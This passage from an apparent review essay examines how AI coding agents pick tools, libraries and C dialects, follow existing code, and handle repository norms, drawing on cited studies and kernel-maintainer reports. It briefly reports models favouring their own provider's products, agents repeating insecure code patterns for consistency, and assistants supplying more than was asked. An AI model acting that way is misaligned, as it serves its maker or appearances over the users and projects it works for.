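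In some categories, the agent almost always chose the same tool. GitHub Actions, which runs tests and releases automatically, made up 94% of the picks in its category, and the payment service Stripe made up 91% in its own. The most common choice overall, however, was to use no tool and write the feature from scratch, which the agent did in 252 cases (12%). This comparison slightly favors custom code, because its total covers 12 categories, while GitHub Actions could be chosen in only one. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the answers labelled as custom code and judged about 80% of the labels correct.

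Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3, using 1,452 picks in 12 mostly new categories. The two agents' most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was custom code.

By the summer, custom code had become even more common. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the first survey's prompts with two newer models. Fable 5, then the most powerful publicly available Claude model, wrote the feature itself in 163 of 761 picks (21.4%). The table compares the models. A *cache* stores results so that a program doesn't have to fetch or compute them again.

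| Model | Newest training data | Custom code, all picks | Custom code, caching only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 11.8% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 13.7% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21.4% | 57% |

Asked to "add caching", Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a popular program that runs separately and holds data in memory. Fable 5 wrote its own small cache and explained that this was enough for a program running as a single process. It named Redis as the eventual replacement all 16 times it did this. Fable evidently had Redis available as an option and chose something else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models always choose the most popular tool.

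### Where the defaults come from

Models may choose libraries and languages because they are common in their training data. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong calls this the biggest driver and notes that rewording a request left the chosen tool unchanged about 76% of the time. That stability is weak evidence for the explanation, because any lasting cause would produce it. The similar preferences of models from different companies are better evidence, since the companies probably train on much of the same public code. In Twist and colleagues' benchmark tests, the models ranked libraries and languages in broadly similar orders, with a median rank correlation (tau) of a little over 0.5.

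The defaults are stronger than frequency alone would explain. Python first became the language with the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, and a model that reproduced GitHub's mix of languages would use the others much more often. Twist and colleagues suspect that model developers include extra Python in the training data or encourage it in *post-training*, the later stage in which they tune a model's answers. Another possible explanation is that Python is more common in short exercises like those in the benchmarks than in code generally.

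Ong and Vikati originally attributed some changes between models to newer training data. In a JavaScript project, Sonnet 4.5 chose the database library Prisma in 79% of its picks, while Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a newer rival. But Amplifying's later report lists the same training cutoff for both models, August 2025. More recent data therefore can't explain the change, but a different mix of data or different post-training still could.

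Sampling temperature seems to have little effect on the variety of languages models choose. Twist and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1.5 for two models. GPT-4o-mini used slightly more languages at the highest setting, and Qwen-2.5-Coder's variety did not change.

An agent also receives standing instructions from the company that built it. According to Ong, Claude Code's instructions recommend no particular framework, but they tell the model to use the project's existing libraries and never to assume that a library is available, which might encourage custom code. The instructions are unlikely to explain why Redis fell from 93% of caching picks in the Python project with Sonnet 4.5 to 29% with Opus 4.6, because the February survey ran all three models in the same version of Claude Code. They could explain part of the later rise in custom code, since Amplifying tested the newer models months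 afterwards and Claude Code may have changed by then.

Another explanation is that agents choose whatever lets them finish the job in the project at hand. In one answer, Fable wrote its own login system because the service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". The most common pick also depended on the project in 13 of 20 categories. For sending email, Fable chose the service Resend 86% of the time for a Next.js website, but in the Python project, whose server can send its own mail, it wrote the code itself 60% of the time. A tool's overall popularity can't explain that difference, though a model might still have learned which tools usually go together. Agents also chose the simplest option when Zhu and colleagues removed every example from a repository, and four agents from two companies made the same six choices almost every time.

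Popular tools may also be easier for models to use correctly. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five models 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% in Python, 68% in C and 24% in Erlang, a much rarer language. In a separate test of larger programs, agents using mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while those using niche tools often needed five to ten. Post-training that rewards working programs would therefore tend to favour mainstream tools, even if nobody intended it.

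Some defaults follow company lines. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, studied 20 tasks, such as storing files online, for which several companies sell comparable services. They calculated

provider bias = (a model's share of picks for its own provider) − (the share that unaffiliated models gave that provider)

on the same tasks. The unaffiliated models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Subtracting their share removes most of the effect of general popularity. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias towards their own provider, and the largest was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents and wrote ten files each, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias rose to 39.2 points.

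Anthropic's models were not in that study, but Amplifying's Codex comparison shows a similar pattern. Codex chose Statsig, which OpenAI had bought, in 27% of its answers about feature flags, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic had bought, in 63% of its answers about JavaScript runtimes, against 13% for Codex, though each gave only 30 answers. Neither study shows that anyone trained the models to favour these products. A company's models may instead have seen more of that company's documentation.

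These explanations are compatible, and the evidence rules out temperature more firmly than it confirms any of the others. Training data probably determines the range of tools a model might choose, and the current project narrows that range. None of these studies compared the same model before and after post-training, which would be necessary to measure its effect.

### A defect or a new convention

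When several options would work equally well, a shared default is useful because, like a convention, it lets people predict what was chosen. A programmer who joins a web project begun by an agent can guess that GitHub Actions runs the tests, and will usually be right. Twist and colleagues add that well-known libraries tend to be well maintained and that code that uses them is more likely to run. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that teams choosing a technology consider how well models handle it. If enough teams did so because they expected others to, a default would become a convention in Lewis's sense.

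The usual worry is a feedback loop in which agents choose a popular tool, their code makes it more popular, and the next models learn from that code. Better tools that arrive later may then never be considered. For example, Polars, a newer alternative to the data library pandas, was gaining followers on GitHub twice as fast as pandas, but none of the eight models in Twist and colleagues' benchmark used it. Gu and colleagues think such a loop is likely, but say nobody has yet separated the effect of AI from the advantages popular tools already had. Ong also says he has not measured the whole loop.

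Drizzle's rise is evidence against the strongest version of this worry, since a newer library displaced an older one within a few model releases. It is also a reason not to treat defaults as conventions, because two projects that began with the same prompt a few months apart could end up with different database libraries without anyone on either team changing their mind.

If every agent writes its own cache, the projects vary less in approach, even though they don't share a library. Each team avoids an outside dependency but has to maintain code that no other project uses or tests. This seems reasonable for a forty-line cache but less so for a login system, where mistakes are more dangerous. Fable chose to write its own code in 64% of its picks for logins.

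Library use looks more varied in established projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) from five coding agents. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, but only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new one to the project's list of dependencies, so most of this variety probably reflects choices that people had already made. The low rate suggests that agents seldom add their preferred libraries to an existing project, but it is weak evidence of what they would choose in a new one.

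Defaults that models share are hardest to defend when the options differ in ways that matter to the user. For example, Python is a poor default for a trading platform if the model that chose it would recommend C++ first when asked for advice. Other models would make the same mistake, but that does little to help the user.

### The gap in the evidence on C

Almost all of this evidence comes from Python and web code. Models came closest to defaulting to C on one of Twist and colleagues' projects, a command-line application for "system-level programming". Qwen-2.5-Coder wrote it in C all 100 times and GPT-3.5-turbo 63 times, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.2 always used Python.

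The largest relevant collection of C programs comes from Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*. They asked eight models to write C programs for 4,000 small tasks, such as sorting an array, and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each one. When choosing among five models, it was right 95.4% of the time. The models therefore have recognisable habits in C, though comments were one of the strongest clues. Removing them lowered another classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%.

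*From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (2024) reviews research on code security, including work on bugs in model-written C such as reliance on undefined behaviour. *LLM-HPC++* (2025) names the edition of C++ in its prompts, so its results can't show which edition a model would have picked. None of these studies measures which edition of C a model writes unprompted, whether it uses a library such as GLib, or how it handles a failed allocation.

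Bisztray and colleagues have published their 32,000 programs, so other researchers could measure some of this with little effort. A compiler set to reject anything newer than C89 could separate the programs that are valid C89 from those that aren't, and a simple script could estimate how many check the result of `malloc`. One sample printed in the paper, a short program by GPT-4o, would fail the C89 test because it contains comments that begin with `//`.

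## How existing code guides a model's choices

Suppose Ann gives the `table_remove` job to a coding agent instead of to Ben. Like Ben, the agent can open the file that contains `table_add` and see that the function returns 0 on success. This return value is a *precedent*, an implementation choice already visible in the code that a programmer or model is extending. But models also have defaults, and the agent's default might be to return 1. Zhu and colleagues tested what agents do when a precedent conflicts with their default.

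The main experiment used a small task manager written in Python with Flask. It had six *endpoints*, the addresses at which a server answers requests. Three dealt with tasks and three with projects, and each had its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. Zhu and colleagues studied six choices that this job leaves open:

| Open choice | What agents do without examples | Other option |
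|---|---|---|
| Name of a field | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Name of a true-or-false field | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Form of an identifier | `1` | `"1"` |
| Shape of the reply | the bare object | the object inside `{"data": …}` |
| Missing task | build the "not found" reply on the spot | raise an error that other code turns into a reply |
| Label for a priority | table lookup | chain of if-else conditions |

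The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex. Each agent did each version of the job 15 times, on a fresh copy of the project each time. The whole study took 5,625 runs. Hidden tests checked that the endpoint worked, and a separate check of the code recorded which option the agent had used.

When the researchers deleted all six endpoints in the first stage, the four agents chose their shared defaults in 359 of 360 runs. In the second stage, the researchers restored the endpoints, and when all six used the opposite option, the agents followed the code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, the agents used a table lookup in 59 of 60 runs without the endpoints, but in none of 60 when every endpoint had an if-else chain.

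The second-stage prompts told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, although they didn't say which conventions. Ann gave Ben no such instruction, but Zhu and colleagues point out that many projects give contributors the same advice. The main experiment has no version without this instruction, so it can't show how much the agents would have copied on their own.

### Nearby files count for more

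Real projects are rarely uniform, so the researchers also mixed the two options. They wrote all six endpoints one way and then switched some to the other. In five of the six pairs, the switched files used the option that agents avoid by default.

| Files switched to the other option | Runs in which agents used it |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| one of the three task files | 21% |
| two of the three task files | 49% |
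| all three task files | 96% |
| all three project files, but no task files | 4% |

The new endpoint returned a task, so the agents copied the task files and almost ignored the project files. Even so, Sonnet had read the project files in all 45 runs in which it chose the form of an identifier and at least one project file disagreed with the task files. It explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs. The instruction to follow existing conventions can't explain why the agents favored the task files either, because it was the same in every run.

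Even among the three task files, some influenced the models more than others. GPT-6 Sol used text identifiers in none of 15 runs when the files that create and update tasks used them, but in all 15 when the files that update and list tasks did. For field names, Sonnet followed a single example in the listing file in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the other task files. Opus showed no clear effect of this kind. The listing file may have had more influence because listing tasks is the existing job most like fetching one, but the study didn't test this.

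Hellendoorn and Devanbu found that code in nearby folders is the best guide to what programmers write next, so it usually makes sense for agents to copy the conventions of nearby code. If the functions in `table.c` return 0 on success and those in `report.c` return 1, a new table function should return 0. Copying causes trouble when a team is halfway through replacing one convention with another. An agent that extends an old file will probably follow the old convention, no matter how many newer files have dropped it.

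### A rule and an example

A team in that position has to tell the agent what it wants. In the third stage, Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints use the option they didn't want. They then tried three kinds of guidance with Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol, testing identifiers and the shape of the reply. They counted a run as a joint success if the resulting endpoint passed the tests and used the wanted option.

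| Guidance in the request | Joint successes out of 60 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| a code example | 38 |
| a written rule | 59 |
| both | 60 |

Most of the failures with an example came from Sonnet with text identifiers. It never adopted them from the snippet in the request, although in the second stage a single existing file that used them had been enough in 10 of 15 runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that an example acts as one more precedent that competes with those in the project.

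The comparison is biased toward the rule, however, because the rule included a statement that it took precedence over the existing code, and the example did not. No version of the experiment gave the rule without that statement, so the results show that agents obey a stated priority, but not that prose works better than code. The rule worked just as well when it was in a *context file*, which holds a project's written instructions for agents.

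The researchers repeated parts of the study on four open-source web servers, two in Python, one in Go and one in TypeScript. For error handling, all 945 working endpoints that they could classify followed the nearby code. For the shape of the reply, 355 of 417 (85%) did. Sonnet was the main exception. In the Go project, it returned a bare object in all 30 runs where every nearby endpoint used a wrapper. Adding a rule to the context file raised joint successes from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. The researchers tested only two choices on these projects, and all four are web servers, so an agent might behave differently in, for example, a C library.

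### What a pattern leaves out

A precedent shows what an earlier programmer did, but usually not why. Suppose every loop in the word counter looks like this:

```c
size_t i;

for (i = 0; i < t->used; i++)
    total += t->items[i].count;
```

Since C99, programmers have been able to declare the variable inside the loop, as in `for (size_t i = 0; …)`. The project may avoid this because one customer's compiler accepts only C89. A new function in the newer style would then break that customer's build, though the team's own test programs could probably use the style. Or the original author may have learned C in 1985 and never changed, in which case nobody would mind the newer style anywhere. The loops are identical in both cases, so neither Ben nor an agent could tell from them whether the older style is a requirement or which code it applies to.

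Copying the older loop is harmless, but agents also copy mistakes. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that when insecure patterns in the surrounding code applied to the new task, agents tended to repeat them, and most of the flaws they introduced were of the same kinds as those already present. In one part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 wrote C and C++ next to insecure code and then reviewed their own work. They could recognise defects in review that they had failed to prevent while writing, so they didn't simply lack the knowledge. The paper suggests that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security.

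### Working out where a rule applies

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, built a tool called RepoNorm that tries to recover a project's rules along with their limits. It represents each norm as

*n* = (*r*, *s*, *c*, *e*)

where *r* is the rule, *s* is its scope (the files it governs), *c* is the condition under which it applies, and *e* is any exception. Suppose a project's guide contains the sentence "For new tests, use pytest", pytest being a Python testing tool. The rule is to use pytest, the scope is the folder of tests, and the condition is that somebody is adding a test. There is no exception. A careless reader might conclude that all the old tests need rewriting, which the sentence doesn't require.

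Unwritten norms are harder to recover. Jinja is a Python library that fills in templates for web pages and other text, and its *filters* are functions that transform a value. Two of them, `first` and `random`, return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. RepoNorm might handle this pattern as follows:

1. It guesses that every filter that reduces a list to a single value returns "undefined" for an empty list.
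2. It looks for other filters that fit the description. `last`, `min` and `max` behave as predicted, but `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string.
3. It narrows the guess to filters that pick out one element of the list, which excludes `sum` and `join`.
4. It checks the narrower version against the code again and, if necessary, against the project's history.

RepoNorm also notes that `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they count as one piece of evidence. An agent that had read only `first` and `random` would have had no reason to doubt the broader rule.

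He and colleagues give an example of what happens without such guidance. Jinja's contributor guide requires a changelog entry for every code change. Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to a filter, wrote tests and updated the filter's documentation, and its code passed all 171 functional checks. But it didn't add a changelog entry, which the task description hadn't mentioned.

The other example involves Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Its splitter rejects text containing *surrogates*, codes that are meant to occur in pairs to represent one character. The existing function catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again. DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks. It kept the repair in the old path, as the task required, but its new path called the splitter without the repair, even though the existing code showed how to do it and a comment explained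 it. All 18 functional checks passed.

To measure such omissions, the researchers built RepoNormBench, which has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects and 160 norms. For each task, they took the share of applicable norms that the agent's code satisfied, and then averaged over the tasks:

compliance = (1/*N*) × Σ [passedᵢ / (passedᵢ + failedᵢ)]

*N* is the number of tasks, passedᵢ is the number of norms that the code for task *i* met, and failedᵢ is the number it broke. The table shows results without extra guidance and then with RepoNorm's list of norms.

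| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All norms | 65.6% → 72.6% | 63.9% → 68.7% | 57.6% → 63.4% |
| Tests, documentation, change lists, style and types | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Behaviour and compatibility | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Norms not fully stated in the task | 52.1% → 61.3% | 50.1% → 55.8% | 43.4% → 49.7% |
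| Tasks with every test and norm passed | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

The models met most norms about behaviour without help, probably because code that breaks them often doesn't work. They did much worse on the work that accompanies a change, such as adding a changelog entry. The function that an agent copies contains no sign of its changelog entry, so precedent is little help there. Ordinary code documentation generated by another tool hardly changed compliance. RepoNorm's gains in the first, second and fourth rows were clear for all three models, but the rise in fully successful tasks was too small to be statistically reliable.

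RepoNorm's accuracy shows how hard it is to infer a project's norms. In a sample of the norms it accepted, 86% were correct, but the accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 in the benchmark. When another model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 84, but only 75% of the sampled norms were correct. Each of the three coding models did each task once per condition. All three were small and inexpensive, so stronger agents may need less help.

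### Patches for established C projects

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could write changes that a C project could accept without edits. They took 212 small changes (187 bug fixes and 25 new features) from the histories of eight projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. GPT-4o, Ministral 3 and Qwen3-Coder each had one attempt at each change, given its original description and the one file it affected.

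The success rate ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the project and the model. GPT-4o did best, making 69 of 212 changes correctly (33%). It succeeded on 60% of the changes to two small libraries but only 13% of those to FFmpeg, which has over a million lines of code.

One task was to add a function to jansson, a library for the JSON data format, that returns the number of elements in an object. The central line of each version was:

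```c
return object->hashtable.size;              /* jansson */
return hashtable_size(&object->hashtable);  /* GPT-4o, Ministral 3 */
return object->hashtable.entries;           /* Qwen3-Coder */
```

Neither `hashtable_size` nor `entries` exists in jansson, so the models' versions don't compile. Both are plausible names, and many C libraries have a function called something like `hashtable_size`. The file the models received didn't show how the project stores the size, so they guessed from how C programmers usually name things. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that models also invent kernel functions, and that letting them look things up in the code and its history helps.

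A model can make this error even when it has been given the definition. In another task, GPT-4o used a field called `head` that didn't exist, although the file it had received listed all the fields.

The projects' tests missed many of the failures. In the seven projects that had tests, 124 of GPT-4o's changes passed them, but the researchers judged only 60 of its changes to those projects correct, so more than half of the changes that passed must have been wrong. Many fixes had come without a test for the bug, so the tests could pass even if the bug remained.

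The success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop, and none of them could search the project, compile the code or try again. An agent would have discovered within seconds that `hashtable_size` doesn't exist. But an agent can also overlook existing code without causing a compile error. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents with access to a whole repository still rewrite functions it already contains, and the tests still pass.

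### What maintainers report

Maintainers see problems that tests miss. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research which found that when Claude Code's proposed changes needed revision, it was often because they didn't meet the project's own standards. In *AI slope reaching our projects* (2026), Even Rouault, who works on the map-data library GDAL, describes asking contributors to cut AI-written tests "to the bare minimum" and to remove comments that only made the code harder to read. How many tests and comments to include is a project convention, even though adding more sounds like good practice.

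Kernel developers worried early on about patches whose senders didn't understand them. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, Corbet (2025) reports that the maintainer David Hildenbrand expected some contributors to simply pass his questions on to the model. Corbet later described a newcomer who sent a large amount of machine-generated documentation for the kernel's memory management and didn't reply when reviewers asked pointed questions. Programmers learn many of a project's conventions in review, but they can't learn them there if they don't reply to reviewers.

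In August 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2026) announced that he would refuse patches written with language models for the kernel's `drivers/staging` directory, except security fixes that the sender has tested on the actual hardware. As Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) explains, this code is full of easy clean-up jobs meant to teach new developers the process. An agent that does these jobs defeats their purpose, even if its patch is perfect. An agent couldn't tell this from the code alone, which just looks untidy. Kroah-Hartman doesn't oppose the tools in general, and has used one to find real bugs elsewhere in the kernel (It's FOSS, *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*).

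By November, opinion among kernel developers was still divided. Lorenzo Stoakes gave up several of his reviewing roles in memory management because of the volume of poor AI-generated patches, by his estimate about half of what he sees, according to Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* (2026). In the same month, Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reported that a test release of the kernel contained many AI-assisted fixes and that Torvalds, who leads the project, was encouraged by the progress on bugs. Both accounts can be true, because a developer who knows the kernel can discard a bad patch before anyone else sees it. Good and bad patches will also be harder to count from now on, because the kernel no longer requires contributors to label AI-assisted work (Posch, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, 2026).

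The database PostgreSQL is also written in C, but the number of late fixes to its version 19 is weak evidence about the quality of machine-written patches. In August 2026, in a thread begun by Haas, *scary patch contest*, its developers discussed why several features had needed so many of these fixes. Richard Guo said he had expected AI tools to make new features more stable by then, but they hadn't. Daniel Gustafsson replied that most of the large features predated good AI tools, and others thought the tools were simply finding more bugs.

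PostGIS, which adds geographical data to PostgreSQL, has had a better experience. Darafei (2026), one of its developers, argues in *LLM policy* that most of the trouble elsewhere comes from projects that don't write down their workflows and standards. He says newcomers give up when they can't find this information, whereas agents carry on and may produce something nobody wanted. In *"Fix all tickets" experiment interim report*, his colleague Regina praised the bug fixes he had made with AI and was especially pleased that they included tests. She also thought he probably had the best record on the team for avoiding mistakes, so the good results may owe as much to his knowledge of PostGIS as to its documentation.

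## Whether models lack the grounding that programmers have

An agent in an established project can copy the code around it. Someone who opens an empty chat window and types "Write a C program that prints the ten most common words in a file" gives a model nothing to copy. It is tempting to conclude that the model lacks something programmers have, a sense of whose program this is. The argument goes roughly like this:

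1. The request does not fix the dialect.
2. A colleague of the requester identifies the dialect from who is asking and where the code will live.
3. A model has learned from the code of many communities, and a bare prompt identifies none of them.
4. So the model's choice reflects its own default and not the requester's practice.

If the sentence really is the model's only input, the conclusion is almost trivial. A kernel developer and a GLib programmer who type the same words get programs drawn from the same distribution:

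*P*(dialect | request, requester) = *P*(dialect | request)

The model may still happen to pick the right dialect, but who sent the request does not affect its choice. The same is true of a person who receives the request on an unsigned postcard. So the argument needs premises showing that programmers usually know more about the requester than that person does, and that models do not.

### What the wording gives away

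Premise 1 is a little too strong, because the wording of a request contains clues. A "program" is normally something a user starts, and it has a `main` function. Most kernel code isn't like that, and a kernel developer would be more likely to ask for a driver or a patch. A student might mention an assignment, and a GLib programmer might write `gchar` out of habit.

Such clues narrow the range but seldom leave only one dialect. The word-count request makes kernel C unlikely, but the requester could still want portable C89, modern C with GLib, or fixed-size arrays for a small device. The people most used to a dialect also have the least reason to name it in a request.

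### How a colleague knows

Ben knows Ann's dialect before she asks him for anything, because he works on the same project. One could object to premise 2 that insiders make mistakes too. In 2016, a Linux kernel contributor used an automatic rewriting rule to move seven LED drivers to a newer registration function. According to *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four of those drivers registered the light under a parent device, so the registration outlived memory that the driver had already freed. The new code compiled, and the bug stayed in the kernel for more than four years.

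But the contributor had used the right dialect. The rule produced ordinary kernel code but didn't account for how four particular drivers worked. Premise 2 is only that a colleague can tell which dialect to use, which is much easier to know.

People often call this kind of knowledge *grounding*, but researchers use the word for several different things. One is the connection between words and what they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the difficulty of establishing it the symbol grounding problem, and pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue on similar lines that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation

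*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

which contains pairs of an expression from *E* and an intention from *I* that a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to recover the intention. In their main example, an octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of the two people who use it to chat. The imitation works for small talk, but when the other person sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to.

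Bender and Koller extend the argument to code. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but without a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. They argue that it could not work out what a program does when it runs. They concede that the tests stored alongside real code would provide partial grounding if the model's developers had equipped it to interpret them. Coding agents now compile programs, run them and read the results, which gives them much more grounding than stored tests would, so the original argument doesn't apply to them in any simple way.

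Grounding of this kind would not settle the choice of dialect either. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. On that definition, all 216 word counters that share an output behaviour mean the same thing, so a model could understand them all perfectly and still have no reason to prefer one.

Their account does include a distinction the argument depends on, between what a sentence means in every context and what a speaker intends by it on one occasion. The listener works out the speaker's intention partly from the situation. "Write a C program" means the same thing whether Ann or a stranger says it, but Ann intends a program that fits her project.

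Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define grounding in conversation as the process by which people together try to reach a shared belief that they have understood each other well enough for their current purposes. The speaker presents something, and the hearer accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. If Ann asks for `table_remove`, Ben replies "Return −1 if the word isn't there?" and Ann says "yes", his question and her answer are both part of the acceptance. Clark and Brennan say that people try to minimise their combined work, not just the speaker's, so it makes sense for Ann to send a short, imperfect request and let Ben ask about the rest.

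The method is less reliable when the reply is a finished program. Clark and Brennan count a suitable next step, such as an answer to a question, as good evidence of understanding. A program that prints the right ten words looks like a suitable next step, so the requester may assume the model understood everything. They would have to read the code to find out that it uses the wrong dialect.

Language models have done poorly at this kind of grounding, though the evidence is old. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations, none of them about programming, and had GPT-3.5 write the turns of the teacher, the emotional supporter or the fundraiser. Its turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. As a teacher, it asked for clarification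 in 0.6% of turns, compared with 3.8% for the human teachers.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using OpenAI's models for their own purposes. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users clarified something in 6% of theirs. In 45% of turns, the assistants supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for. One correction the paper gives as an example is "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", a complaint about a choice the request had left open.

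The paper says that models are three times less likely to clarify than humans, but the humans in that comparison were users, who have a different role in the conversation. When people played the assistant in another set of conversations, they too asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The tasks were different, so this doesn't show that models ask often enough. The clearer contrast is that the human assistants gave more than was asked for in only 5% of turns.

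A third kind of grounding comes from working on a program with other people. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, which he calls a theory. Somebody who has this theory can explain how the program relates to the world, justify each part of it, and see how best to change it. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways, "all correct", but some fit the theory and others are patches that slowly ruin the program.

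His main case concerns two groups of programmers. Group A wrote a compiler, and group B set out to extend it for a slightly larger language. Group B was highly motivated and had the annotated source code, full documentation and much written discussion of the design. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored what the compiler could already do and would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A spotted these at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

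Premise 2 requires much less than this. Ben must know that Ann's request is for a project whose functions return −1 on failure, but he needn't be able to justify that design. An outsider who knows C well could choose the right dialect after hearing only "it's for the kernel". The relevant grounding is therefore knowing which working practice a request comes from. Programmers usually learn this by taking part in the practice, but they can also ask. They also need to know what words refer to, which Bender and Koller discuss, but that isn't enough to tell them which practice a request comes from.

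### Knowing a dialect and knowing which one applies

Premise 3 assumes that the model can write the requester's dialect but can't tell that it should. The model may never have learned the dialect, and adding "in Linux kernel style" to the prompt would help only a model that already knows that style.

In Normcore Tech's *Write code with your Alphabet Radio on* (2024), the programmer Vicki Boykis describes code from language models as a compressed average of the whole field, and adds that models haven't been trained on the millions of lines of good code on companies' private servers. This is a serious objection to premise 3 for a company with its own libraries, since a model can't call functions that weren't in its training data unless somebody supplies them. The objection is weaker for the kernel or GLib, whose source code is public.

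There is also direct evidence that models contain alternatives they rarely use. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied three small open models and five pairs of options. One pair was NumPy and its rival CuPy. They collected prompts that pointed to each option and recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged these for each option and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, *v*. Then they gave the model a prompt that named neither library and added the direction to its activations, *h*:

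*h′* = *h* + α*v*

Here α controls the strength of the push. Without the push, the models rarely used C++, CuPy or the Boost libraries. With it, they used the target option much more often, sometimes even when the prompt asked for the opposite. Adding a single direction can't teach a model a new library, so the models must have already learned the alternatives. Rarer options were harder to elicit, which suggests that models learn less common dialects less well. Another model judged only which language or library the output used, so the steered programs may have used it badly.

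A more practical test is to name a language and check whether the model follows its conventions. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested models on functional languages such as Haskell, OCaml and Scala, whose programmers prefer to build new values instead of changing existing ones. GPT models wrote in the requested language but often still changed arrays and lists in place.

*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) asked five chatbots to write checksum routines that complied with MISRA C++, the C++ counterpart of the MISRA C guidelines. None complied fully, and violations ranged from 13 in DeepSeek's code to 67 in Meta AI's. These numbers don't show whether naming MISRA had any effect, since that would require a count for code written without the instruction. Full compliance is also a harsh standard, because people who write MISRA code normally rely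 on a checking tool to find their violations.

A general request for good style is weaker still. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of asking a small model, DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, for readable, simple and robust code on 20 Python tasks. The code improved slightly in some respects, but three of the four wordings made it less likely to be correct, and the worst reduced the share of correct programs from 67.0% to 37.5%. A request for "Linux kernel style" names a community whose habits the model could adopt, which "good style" doesn't, but it works only if the model associates the right habits with the name. *Show and Tell* (2025) treats instructions and code examples as separate ways of controlling style, and an example has the advantage of showing the habits directly.

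The best evidence on C comes from Yang and colleagues' kernel study. They gave models an old driver and the source code of a newer kernel, and asked them to update the driver. In 134 tasks the old driver no longer compiled with the new kernel. In the other 182 it still compiled, but kernel developers had moved to a newer way of doing the same thing. The table shows how often each model's change matched the developers' own.

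| Model | Old driver no longer compiles | Old driver still compiles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 41.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.8% | 3.3% |

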